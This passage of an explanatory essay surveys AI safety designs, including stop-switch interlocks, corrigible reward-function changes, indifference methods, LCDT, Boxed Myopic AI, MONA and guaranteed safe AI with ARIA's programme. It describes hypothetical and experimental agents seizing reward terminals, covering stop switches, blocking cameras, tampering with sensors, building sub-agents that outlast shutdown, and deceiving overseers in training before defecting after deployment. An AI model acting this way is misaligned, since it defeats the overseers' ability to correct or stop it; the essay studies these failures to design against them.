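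Another design, the *short-horizon* agent, plans only N steps ahead, although it keeps acting indefinitely. If the robot in the example plans two rounds ahead with the accurate model, it expects 15 parcels from delivering and 10 from parking, so it delivers. With three rounds the options are equal, and with four or more it parks. With a short horizon, mistakes in the reward function about the distant future also do little harm, and people in a conflict with the agent could exploit its failure to plan ahead. But the agent can't make useful investments that take more than N steps to produce a benefit.

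The interlock design depends on where the switch acts. After a press, the program outputs "do nothing", and the record stores that output as the action. The learning program therefore finds that little happens when the robot does nothing, which is true with or without a switch. If the switch instead cut the power to the motors, L would come to predict that the wheels stop turning after a press, whatever the program commands. The missing arrow would then be back in the planning world, and the designers would have to find it in the learned model and remove it.

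### Letting people change the goal

Designers are unlikely to get a complicated goal right on the first attempt. Holtman gives the example of an agent that is meant to make people happy and gets a reward for each smiling person. When it starts using drugs to make people smile, its owners want to send it a better reward function through an input terminal.

With an accurate planning world, the agent has a reason to take over the terminal. For example, an agent whose current reward function counts new paperclips could either make ten paperclips or type in a function that always returns 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

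| Action | Reward now | Next reward, if the new terminal signal counts | Next reward, if the current signal counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | at most 10 | same for both actions |
| Type in the new function | 0 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | same for both actions |

If future rewards depended on the new signal, even a 1% chance of winning a fight over the terminal would make the fight worthwhile. Holtman therefore redirects the arrows in the planning model. In this counterfactual planning world, every future reward depends on the terminal's current signal, and later signals don't affect the planned actions. Making paperclips is then better than fighting by 10. When people send a new reward function, the next planning world starts from the new signal, so the agent acts on it without having planned for the change.

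Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse almost the same design, which they call *current-RF optimization* (RF stands for reward function). If Θₜ is the reward function at time t, an ordinary agent at time k maximises the first of these sums, and a current-RF agent maximises the second:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)  →  Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

This change alone doesn't make the agent accept corrections. If the agent predicts that a new reward function will change how it acts later, it has a reason to keep the old one. To remove that reason, the agent must also plan as if it would keep following its current function.

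Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference in a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past a user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. They worked out what an optimal agent of each type would do:

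| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current function, and expects later changes to affect its actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current function, and plans as if it would never change | Doesn't avoid the user or change the tiles, and collects diamonds |
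| Treats the intended function as a hidden fact to learn about | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Uses the function it would have had if it had simply gone to the user and stayed there | Predicts that this function rewards diamonds, and collects them |

Unlike the third agent, the last two can prepare for corrections they expect. But an agent that wants to learn the intended reward function might interrogate the user by force, and it might ignore a genuine correction if it wrongly considers the correction uninformative. The third agent will follow any correction, even an accidental one, because it has no reason to protect its reward function.

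These conclusions hold only if the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, changing it might help persuade them to cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also point out that a causal diagram can prove only that an incentive is absent, because an arrow shows that one quantity may influence another without showing whether the agent would benefit from that influence.

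None of this stops an agent from giving its reward function false input. In another version of the grid, the agent can put pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens, so the reward function receives false images even though the function itself is correct. Everitt and colleagues discuss a proposal to base rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the latest image. An agent that has covered its lens with fake diamonds would presumably know that it has not collected any. The method works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs, which is hard if they are the hidden states of a neural network.

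### Changing the reward instead of the model

Stuart Armstrong had been working on *indifference methods* since 2010. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) explains several of them with the example of a robot at a concert. The robot's job at the entrance is to give wristbands to adults, and it can check IDs first. People then check 1% of the guests. Later, the robot works at the bar and gets a reward for serving drinks to guests with wristbands. A robot that maximises its total reward gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks.

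One solution is to make the bar reward depend on whether a guest *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. Nothing the robot does at the entrance can change that, so it gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. This requires a suitable default policy, here "always check", and the robot must be able to work out what would have happened under that policy.

Another method, *effective disbelief*, makes an agent act as if some event X could never happen. The designers give it a fixed reward c whenever X happens, whatever else it does. Its expected reward is then

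P(X) · c + (1 − P(X)) · E[R | not X]

If the agent can't change P(X), the only part it can improve is E[R | not X], its expected reward when X doesn't happen. It therefore behaves exactly like an agent that is certain X won't happen. For the concert robot, X could be "nobody checks this guest's ID". The robot knows that X is true 99% of the time, but it chooses as if someone were about to check every guest's ID, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

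Designers can get the same behaviour from an accurate model with a modified reward as from a false model with the original reward. Holtman had previously built an agent with an input terminal by adding a balancing term to its reward, and that agent behaves identically to the counterfactual planner. Holtman prefers the counterfactual planner because its safety properties are visible in the diagram, whereas those of the earlier agent needed long proofs.

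A related method compensates an agent when its goal changes by giving it the reward it would have expected under the old goal. The agent then has no reason to cause or prevent the change. But it also has no reason to keep the compensation rule. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* notes that deleting the rule would not change the agent's expected reward.

### Treating other agents as beyond influence

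Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, propose a more sweeping edit to prevent agents from deceiving people. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the best consequences in a causal model. An agent using *lonely CDT*, or LCDT, finds every path in the model from its current decision to any other decision and removes the last arrow on each path. The other decisions may be made by people, other programs or the agent itself later. The agent then gives each of them a fixed probability distribution. It can still learn how its actions affect people, because it removes the arrows only when it chooses.

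One test of LCDT is a problem in which an agent faces a series of decisions and doesn't know how far along it is. An overseer sees each action during training, but nobody does after deployment. Defecting ends the series and earns 1 in training or 4 after deployment. A deceptive agent would cooperate in training and defect later. An LCDT agent assumes that it can't influence the overseer, so it believes that its action makes no difference in training, but it still expects to gain from defecting after deployment. It therefore always defects, and although its goals are no better than the deceptive agent's, its designers catch it during training because it doesn't hide them.

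LCDT severely limits what an agent can do. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that an LCDT agent can't even ask someone to open a door, since it assumes that asking has no effect. In a comment on the proposal, Holtman classifies LCDT as a form of counterfactual planning and adds that an LCDT agent whose rewards come directly from a person would consider all its actions equally good. Shimi and Hubinger therefore suggest using LCDT mainly for simulation, where an agent can predict what a careful person would answer without needing to influence that person.

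LCDT also permits interference that bypasses people's decisions. Suppose the stop switch cuts the power to the robot's motors, and the robot can talk the caretaker out of pressing it or put a cover on it. Either would in fact work every time. LCDT keeps the probability that the caretaker tries to press it at 0.5. If the robot also assumes that it will go on delivering in later rounds, it expects the following:

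| Action in round 1 | Parcels the robot expects to deliver |
|---|---|
| Deliver | 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30 |
| Talk to the caretaker | 0 + 0.5 × 40 = 20 |
| Cover the switch | 0 + 40 = 40 |

The robot won't try to manipulate the caretaker, but it will cover the switch, because the path from the cover to the motors contains no decision. It has no reason to hide this, so people may notice in time. For the same reason, LCDT doesn't rule out long-term plans. Shimi and Hubinger describe an agent that starts building a factory because it thinks it will probably continue the work later.

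All of this requires a model that labels every decision-maker. If a learned model represents a person as muscles and nerves, with no node for the person's decisions, there is nothing to cut, and the agent can plan to deceive that person.

### Boxed Myopic AI

In 2020, Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proposed *Boxed Myopic AI*, a design that doesn't need a false model. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its answers and gives it rewards. It tries to maximise its reward only until the end of the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. Its model may include a great deal about the outside world, but any effect it has there comes too late to change that episode's rewards.

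The operator can carry an answer out of the room afterwards, and the answer may then have large effects, good or bad, but the agent gains nothing by steering those effects. While the operator is in the room, the agent still has a reason to manipulate them into giving high rewards.

The design depends on the walls and on what the agent learns about its rewards. Past rewards might also fit a model in which events outside the room matter. To make such models unlikely, the learning method favours models that need little memory, on the assumption that modelling the room alone takes less memory than modelling the rest of the world as well. The argument that a chess-only learner is unlikely to come to believe in a computer on Earth rests on the same sort of assumption.

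In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a training method called MONA. The agent optimises only its immediate reward at each step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. In one test, an agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. It learned to block the camera and push in more boxes when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not when trained with MONA. An agent trained with MONA gives up good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee, and a test on a small grid is weak evidence of how much performance that would lose in practice.

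The designs differ in what the designers have to change and in what they must assume:

| Design | What the designers change | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | The planning world ends after N steps | Harmful plans take more than N steps to pay off |
| Safety interlock | The planning world contains no way to stop the agent | The interlock acts on the program's output, so L doesn't include it |
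| Current reward function | The present function scores all future states | The function affects the world only through the agent's actions |
| Effective disbelief | The reward is constant whenever some event happens | The agent can't influence the probability of the event |
| LCDT | No arrows lead from the agent's choice to other decisions | The model labels all decision-makers correctly |
| Boxed Myopic AI | The room is sealed, and opening it ends the episode | The agent learns that only events in the room affect its reward |

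### Would a clever agent see through the false model?

Holtman distinguishes the agent in the planning world from the agent in the real world. Only the first pursues the reward R, and its world has no interlocks. The second just performs the action chosen in the planning world. Holtman therefore rejects the expectation that an intelligent agent would notice that the interlocks stand in the way of its goal and remove them. More intelligence improves L or the search for π\*, but no step in the program compares the planning world with reality and acts on the difference.

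This reply works well for a program that has these separate parts. It is weaker for a neural network trained to choose actions directly, because nobody can inspect such a network and confirm that it plans in the edited world. Holtman notes that designers could in theory train a network to imitate a counterfactual planner, but that the training might take impractically long.

Even with separate parts, the agent may have other reasons to control the button. Holtman imagines an agent whose goal is to make paperclips and that considers threatening people until they help. If L predicts people accurately, it may predict that they are more likely to give in when they can't reach the button. The button does nothing in the planning world, but the people there may still believe that it works, so blocking access to it is a useful first step in the threat.

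### Plans that outlast the switch

Suppose the parcel robot can spend the first round building a helper that delivers ten parcels in each later round. In the planning world without a working switch, delivering alone gives 50 parcels, and building the helper first gives 0 + 4 × 20 = 80. So the robot builds the helper, which keeps delivering even if the caretaker then presses the switch. The robot built the helper to deliver more parcels, not to keep deliveries going after the switch was pressed, but it also had no reason to give the helper a switch.

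Holtman calls this the *sub-agent problem* and considers it unsolved. The limit on expected reward can help. If the designers set it at 60 parcels, the planner's estimate of 80 triggers the interlock, which stops the robot before it builds anything. But the estimate might pass the limit only after the helper is running, and the interlock would then stop only the robot. Designers would also have to choose a limit high enough to allow useful work and low enough to catch dangerous plans, without knowing those plans in advance.

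### Accidents and attacks on the computer

An agent that has no incentive to change its switch's signal may still break the switch as a side effect. In Holtman's paperclip example, the terminal is made of metal, which the agent may use for paperclips. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and supply metal near the factory that is easier to get. This works only for uses that the designers think of, so it has the same weakness as adding preconditions for bolts and glue.

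Like the agent with the magic box and the camera, this one might tamper with the source of its reward, here the paperclip sensors or its computer's memory. Holtman suggests capping the reward at each step, so that the agent could gain at most some amount B from tampering. Sensors around the computer trigger a penalty of 200B if they detect an intrusion. A plan with a 1% chance of detection would gain at most B and lose 2B on average, so it wouldn't be worthwhile. The penalty deters tampering only if L predicts the sensors well. Holtman doesn't claim that any of these measures eliminates the risk, and recommends using several at once.

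### People in a false world

An accurate L will predict how the people in the planning world would react to the false situation. In simulations that Holtman ran for an earlier paper, people in such a world physically attacked the agent because their input terminal didn't work. The agent's real behaviour then depended on a conflict that existed only in its planning world. The parcel robot might predict that the caretaker will press the switch, see that nothing happens and come back with an axe. Locking him out would make sense in the planning world, but it would also keep him away from the real switch, which works.

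Designers can make further edits, but the results are hard to foresee. Giving the simulated people powerful weapons might discourage an agent from starting a fight, yet Holtman warns that it could make an agent with an input terminal more dangerous.

A false model can also leave an agent unprepared for real events. A robot that never plans for being stopped has no reason to avoid being halfway up a staircase with a heavy load when someone presses the switch. Designers could add a shutdown routine that first puts the load down. They could also have the planner account for a possible stop but treat its probability as unaffected by the agent's actions. In 2025, the philosopher Elliott Thornley made a related proposal to train agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Under some further conditions, such agents choose as if they could not affect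 how long they run.

In the five-round example, this means removing the arrow from "parking" to "switch pressed" and keeping the arrow from the switch to the robot. The robot expects 30 parcels from delivering and 20 from parking, so it delivers, and its estimate of 30 is correct.

### Where the false model comes from

Michael Cohen objects to relying on supplied models because he thinks people can't write a model of the real world by hand. Counterfactual planning avoids part of this problem, since the agent learns most of the model and the designers only edit it. Holtman's definitions also cover an agent that learns its model in advance and then never changes it. Such a model is close to a supplied one, except that nobody had to write it.

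However, the agent has to predict a world from which it has no data. One of Holtman's designs is an *oracle*, a program that answers questions about the future. To keep it from giving self-fulfilling answers, people in its planning world always see a blank screen instead of the answer. But in reality people always see an answer, so the record contains no examples of what they do without one. To fill this gap, the designers could sometimes hide the answer, or the learning program could use cases where people saw an answer to an unrelated question.

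The designers also have to find the right part of the model to edit. If the learned model is a readable list of objects with positions and speeds, they can add a wall around the computer or remove a weapon, but a hidden state like MuZero's has no entry labelled "switch" or "caretaker". Signals that enter or leave the agent's own program, such as a stop command or a new reward function, are the easiest to edit because the designers built those connections themselves. People, vases and anything else the agent has learned about from its surroundings are much harder.

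## Who could write a model good enough to be useful?

Anyone can read the parcel model in a few minutes and notice that it leaves out vases, bolts and string. The designers would have to add such things to prepare the robot for a real building, and every addition would make the model harder to check.

To add string to the model, the designers need a fluent *tied(p, q)* for each pair of parcels, which means one fluent for two parcels and 4,950 for a hundred. They can declare all of these in a single line of PDDL, but they must also change *move* so that it drags along any parcel tied to the one in the gripper, and any parcel tied to that one. If the model also includes bolts, *move* must fail when the robot is holding a parcel tied to a bolted one. Each new rule may interact with every earlier rule in this way, so the designers have 45 pairs to check with ten rules and 1,225 with fifty.

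Leaving string out of the model also rules out some useful plans. If someone has tied p1 to p2, fetching p1 brings p2 along, so a planner that can represent this needs only four actions. A planner with the small model will never find that plan. A small model is easy to check but limits what the agent can do. Expanding it allows more useful plans, but makes it harder to write and can let more mistakes go unnoticed. Michael Cohen's doubt that people can write a model of the real world by hand applies to large models.

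### A small model with useful results

Some small models are enough for valuable work. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven but needs more additions. Programs can apply his method repeatedly to larger matrices by treating them as 2 × 2 matrices whose entries are smaller matrices. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, this takes 7¹⁰ multiplications, or about 282 million, instead of 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

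In 2022, Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind presented AlphaTensor, which searches for such methods by playing a game for one player:

1. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers. It records which products of entries from the two matrices belong in which entry of the answer. For 2 × 2 matrices, the array has 64 entries, of which eight are 1 and the rest 0.
2. A move consists of three lists of numbers, u, v and w. The program subtracts uᵢ · vⱼ · wₖ from the entry at position (i, j, k).
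3. The game ends when every entry is 0. Each move corresponds to one multiplication, so the shortest game gives the method with the fewest multiplications.

The usual method clears the board in eight moves, removing a single 1 with each, and Strassen's method takes seven. AlphaTensor plays the game using a variant of AlphaZero's search and learning. For a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix, it reduced the best known number of multiplications from 80 to 76. For 4 × 4 matrices, it needed 47 multiplications instead of the 49 that Strassen's method gives, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

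This model of matrix multiplication leaves out nothing that could make an answer wrong, because the operation is exactly what mathematicians define it to be. Anyone can check a result by adding up the moves and comparing the total with the starting board. The answer also stays correct outside the game, which is not true of most plans.

The rules of the game can't determine how fast a method runs, because speed depends on how a chip moves data around. Even here, the researchers had to get one number from outside the formal world, so they ran finished methods on real processors and added the measured time to the reward. DeepMind reported that the resulting methods multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than commonly used ones on the same hardware. The reward didn't account for rounding errors, so nothing in it steered AlphaTensor away from methods that make them worse.

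### Guaranteed safe AI

Delivering parcels or running a power grid does not reduce to a game with a few lines of rules. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to use formal models in such settings. It has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states in the model's terms which effects are acceptable
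- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the model

Unlike a classical planner, the AI system can choose its actions by any method and may represent much that the world model leaves out. Only the verifier's check has to stay within the world model. The system might be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier must approve each proposed action before it takes effect.

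The proposal is more plausible than it may sound, because a model can be much simpler than a policy that acts well in it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are far simpler than a policy that plays it well. The difference is even greater for AlphaTensor's game.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

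| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models from science |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
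| 4 | Models that someone has formally proved to be correct simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

Level 5 is less strange than it looks. A proof that the program never commands a speed above one metre per second needs no facts about the building, because it concerns only the program's output. But the proof can't show that the robot won't hit anyone.

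Specifications fall into eight levels. At the lowest levels, there is no specification, or a group of people judges whether the system is safe. The middle levels use hand-written rules for limited properties, or rules written in logic that rely on neural networks to recognise things such as people. At higher levels, an AI system writes a specification in parts small enough for people to audit. The top level would encode everything that people want in every context, which nobody knows how to do.

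Verifiers fall into eleven levels. The lower levels are kinds of testing, including automatic searches for inputs that make the system fail. From level 8, the verifier can quantify how much of the system's behaviour it hasn't covered. At level 9, it gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, and that limit is zero if it has found a complete proof. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think that strong guarantees require at least level 8.

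They argue that testing alone isn't enough for dangerous systems, because testers may miss a serious fault and a system may behave differently after deployment. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging, but an AI system, unlike a bridge, could search for conditions that its engineers forgot to consider.

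### What a certificate would establish

Suppose the parcel robot must not hit anyone in the doorway. The designers can't predict where the caretaker will be, so their model allows him to be in the doorway on every trip. The robot checks two sensors before each crossing and waits if either detects a person. According to the model, each sensor misses a person at most once in a thousand checks, the sensors' errors are independent, and nobody can step into the doorway after the check. The eight-step plan crosses the doorway four times, so the probability of hitting the caretaker is at most

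4 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000004

A verifier could certify this limit of four in a million without any theory of the caretaker's habits. The certificate would hold no matter which program chose the robot's other actions, as long as a simple, separate program blocked each crossing until both sensors were clear. However, it wouldn't show that the robot delivers anything, because the robot would wait for as long as the caretaker stood in the doorway.

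Suppose dust settles on both sensors, so that they always miss the same people. The probability of a collision could then be as high as 4 × 0.001, or 0.4%, a thousand times the certified limit. The proof would still be valid because, as Brian Cantwell Smith pointed out, it relates the program to the model and not to the building.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including doubts about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and a proof shows that the system is safe in the model, then the system is safe in reality with probability at least

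(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this gives 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million. A robot that takes one step every second for a day needs an ε of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to reach 99%. The designers would have to observe about 26 million steps without an error in the model to show, with 95% confidence, that ε is that low. That would take about 300 days, and the result would apply only to conditions like those in the test.

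The value of ε also depends on which actions the system takes. A model may be accurate for the actions a cautious driver would take and wrong for unusual ones. A search for the best plan that passes the check tends to find plans that rely on the model's mistakes, as it did with the faulty *pick* action. The designers therefore need a limit on ε that holds for whatever plan the search returns, and they can't get one by testing ordinary plans.

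### Is the world too complicated?

Critics of this approach doubt that anyone can model biological or social systems formally. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about the physical world would also require impossible measurements of its starting state.

This can be a serious problem in chaotic systems. Suppose a ball in a closed box full of pins bounces once a second, and any error in its predicted position doubles with each bounce. To predict its position a minute ahead to within a centimetre, someone would have to measure its starting position to within about 10⁻²⁰ metres, far less than the width of a proton. But they could show that the ball stays in the box without predicting its path, as long as they knew how fast it can move and how strong the walls are.

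The main reply to both objections comes from Dalrymple and colleagues, who say that the model only has to be detailed enough for the specification, not complete. Where the designers can't predict something, the model can allow a range of possibilities, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe in all of them. They recommend this approach for modelling people, since an accurate and readable model of human behaviour would itself amount to a very advanced AI system. The same method works for missing measurements. If nobody has weighed the parcels, the proof can cover every weight from zero to twenty kilograms.

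With this method, wide ranges can make it impossible to certify anything useful. If the model allows people to do anything physically possible, they could throw themselves at the robot, and the only safe robot might be one that is switched off. The relevant effects of a chatbot's answer depend almost entirely on what people do with it, so if the model lets them do anything, no answer is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a formal specification of "never give harmful advice" would need a very detailed world model. The approach therefore seems much better suited to walls, valves and doors than to advice.

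They also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that a sufficiently accurate world model is possible. I find this less convincing. A dangerous system might contain an accurate model that people can't extract in a form they can audit. And an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. They reply more convincingly that every method for making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that with a formal model they are at least written down where regulators and other outsiders can challenge them.

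A monitor might detect wrong assumptions while the system is running. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest switching to a simpler backup controller when observations no longer fit the model. A self-driving car, for example, can't turn off its controller on a motorway, so the backup has to bring it to a safe stop. The designers can also certify the system for only a short period and check it again before it continues, which gives errors less time to build up. A monitor could detect the fault in the two dusty sensors if it had a third to compare them with. It still wouldn't detect the broken vase, and some harm is done before any monitor can raise an alarm.

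### Who would write the proofs?

Formal proofs about software have taken an enormous amount of work. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification. The project took around 20 person-years. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, concedes that proof effort has scaled poorly with the size of the system. She also cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job that might have taken an engineer between two and 17 weeks. Even if proof effort grew only in proportion to length, proving that much code correct at the seL4 rate would take about 37 person-years.

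AI systems could close this gap by writing the proofs as well. A proof is much easier to check than to find, and a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people wouldn't have to trust the system that found the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine training a prover on mathematics and computer science alone. It could act only by adding proved facts to a library, and it would learn little about the rest of the world. The prover resembles Cohen's learner that has only ever seen chess, but the barrier is weaker because mathematicians' papers reveal much more about the people who made them than a chess board does.

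Even with better provers, somebody still has to write a description of the doorway, the sensors and the people.

### Models written by language models

For systems too complex to model by hand, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a program that includes probabilities. People could read this program, unlike the weights of a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues expect making the world model accurate to be one of the main difficulties.

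Researchers have tested how well language models write planning models in PDDL. In 2024, Max Zuo and colleagues published Planetarium, a benchmark that asks for a much smaller piece of work. The domain already exists, for example Gripper or stacking blocks, and the language model only has to translate a description of one task into an initial state and a goal. For GPT-4o, the results were:

| Property of the PDDL that GPT-4o wrote | Share |
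|---|---|
| A program can read it | 96.1% |
| The task has a solution | 94.4% |
| It describes the task in the text | 24.8% |

Zuo and colleagues measured the last property by turning each answer and the correct version into graphs and using a program to test whether the two represented the same task. Without such a test, the answers would have looked excellent, since a planner could find plans for nearly all of them. In the parcel problem, if the language model omits *free* from the initial state, the planner reports that there is no plan, and somebody will look for the cause. If the model puts p2 in room A by mistake, the planner returns a valid four-step plan for fetching p1 alone, and the mistake may go unnoticed.

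Writing a whole domain is harder. In 2023, Lin Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 write PDDL for more than 40 actions, including household chores. GPT-4 made mistakes, but corrected them after people and automatic checkers pointed them out in ordinary language. The corrected PDDL was good enough for a planner to solve 48 difficult tasks. In 2025, Mengkang Hu and colleagues used a benchmark called Text2World to compare many language models on about a hundred domains. Those trained to reason at length did best, but even the best of them had limited ability to write correct domains.

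If the environment is available, a program can look for mistakes by trying things out. Sadegh Mahdavi and colleagues (2024) used random walks for this:

1. Choose random sequences of actions that the written model allows, and try them in the environment.
2. Choose random sequences that work in the environment, and test whether the model allows them.
3. Score the model by how far the sequences get, and give the language model the errors so that it can write a better version.

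The first test reveals a missing precondition, because an action that the model allows will fail, and the second reveals an unnecessary one. Models that are partly right also get partial credit, so the language model can improve them gradually. With this method, GPT-4 and a planner solved an average of 66% of the tasks across ten environments, compared with 29% when GPT-4 wrote the plans itself.

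Some of the best results of 2025 came from world models written in Python. Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a language model the rules of a game in English and a few recorded games. The language model wrote functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state and score the result. A program turned the recorded games into tests and sent any failures back to the language model for repair. Monte Carlo tree search then used the finished code to choose moves. For games with hidden cards, the language model also wrote a function that guesses the hidden state from what a player has seen. The researchers tried ten games, including four new ones that no language model could have seen in training. In nine of the ten, the search played as well as or better than Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly.

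PoE-World, another system from 2025, learns from experience instead of from rules. A language model writes many small programs, each describing one regularity, such as how a character falls, and the system learns how much weight to give each. From a short recording of play in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game on which MuZero had scored zero, it produced a model that a planner could use on new levels.

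These tests used language models from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But mistakes are also unusually easy to find in games and PDDL domains, because the real rules are available as a program. The tests built from recorded games cover only what happened in those games. If the code gets one rule wrong, and that rule matters in one of every thousand moves, a recording of 300 moves has a 26% chance of including such a case, and a recording of 3,000 moves has a 95% chance. In a building, the rare case may be one in which somebody gets hurt, and nobody wants to cause an injury in order to record it.

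### Errors that reach the specification

In guaranteed safe AI, the specification uses the model's vocabulary, so a mistake in the model changes what the specification means. Suppose a language model writes a robot's world model and includes a fluent *broken(vase)*. It writes a rule that the vase breaks if the robot touches it, but leaves out the parcel sticking out of the gripper. The designers then require that *broken(vase)* never become true. The verifier proves that the robot always passes the vase at a distance of ten centimetres, but the parcel sticks out by twenty and can hit it. Readers will take "the vase never breaks" in its ordinary sense, but the certificate only proves that the robot itself never touches the vase.

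A better verifier can't find this mistake, because verifiers take the model as given. According to the newsletter *March April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), software users have to trust the specification and the checker. For a physical system, they also have to trust the world model. Ammann argues that as AI systems take over more of the proof work, everything depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to understand and audit them carefully.

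One way to audit a model is to have several systems write it independently and search for situations in which the versions disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for specifications, with AI systems producing examples that two candidates classify differently. A person can then decide which is right without reading all the code. This kind of search can't detect an omission that every version shares. If each of three systems has a 10% chance of omitting the parcel, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three omit it is only 0.1%. But language models are trained on much of the same text, so they may omit the same things, and the true figure could be close to 10%.

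The learned system might also leave something out because the omission helps a plan it favours. A proof checker protects well against a dishonest prover because it rejects invalid proofs, however persuasive they look, but no comparable test exists for such omissions from a world model. Ammann's plan assumes that AI systems can help a great deal without people trusting them blindly, but she lists as an open question how much of that help depends on the systems being reliable and well aligned.

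### ARIA's programme

David Dalrymple (davidad) had published a more ambitious plan in 2022, the *open agency architecture*. People and AI systems would together build a formal model of the parts of the world that matter for preventing a catastrophe. Representatives of different groups would negotiate which outcomes in the model are acceptable. An AI system would then act only on a policy that a verifier had checked against the model and the negotiated outcomes. The plan depends on the hypothesis that a model can be accurate enough for this and still be one that people understand as well as they understand existing science.

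He later directed a smaller attempt, the Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding agency. The £59 million programme started in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to build a *gatekeeper*, an AI workflow that would release a system for a particular job only with a mathematical safety guarantee. Ammann writes that successful examples were meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

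Nine teams began work on applications in 2025. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of them. One builds probabilistic models of business processes and checks automated systems against them. The other is working to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid, where operators haven't adopted learning agents because the agents lack safety guarantees. Modelling even one industry can take a lot of work. Before building its models, a third team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

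ARIA had set aside £18 million for an organisation that would develop the machine learning needed for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that he had cancelled this part of the programme because he expected general AI models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would be successful. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing and checking formal models. It later cancelled the second round of physical applications as well, but let existing projects finish.

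Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now a technical adviser. According to her revised plan from May 2026, an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the programme will instead try to make society more resilient. ARIA adds that the original plan assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which has turned out to be false. Dalrymple has also lowered his expectations. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that he told the *Guardian* that the science needed to make AI systems reliable probably won't arrive in time, so the next best thing is to control and limit the damage.

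None of these reasons is a failed attempt to model a grid or a supply chain, so the change is weak evidence against formal models of the physical world. But it leaves the boldest part of the proposal untested.

By late 2026, the programme's applications were in cybersecurity. ARIA is paying £22 million for eight projects that use AI to write proofs about real software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. In a further call for proposals, now open, ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions" and has a separate team attack each finished system. The programme's tools are still meant for broader models. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on a common language in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications and proofs. Ammann wants this language to cover chance,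 continuous motion and neural networks, and hopes to apply it eventually to power grids, epidemics and the climate. For scientific models of that kind, she expects the aim may have to shift from proving correctness to proving consistency.

Software is a sensible place to start, because people wrote the rules a program follows and the verifier can read them. In an earlier American programme, helicopter software with formally verified parts, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers. But the model of a computer also leaves things out, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, reading one row of cells very rapidly can change bits in neighbouring rows, although in the usual formal model, reading a cell changes nothing.

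## Can a language model be held to a supplied model?

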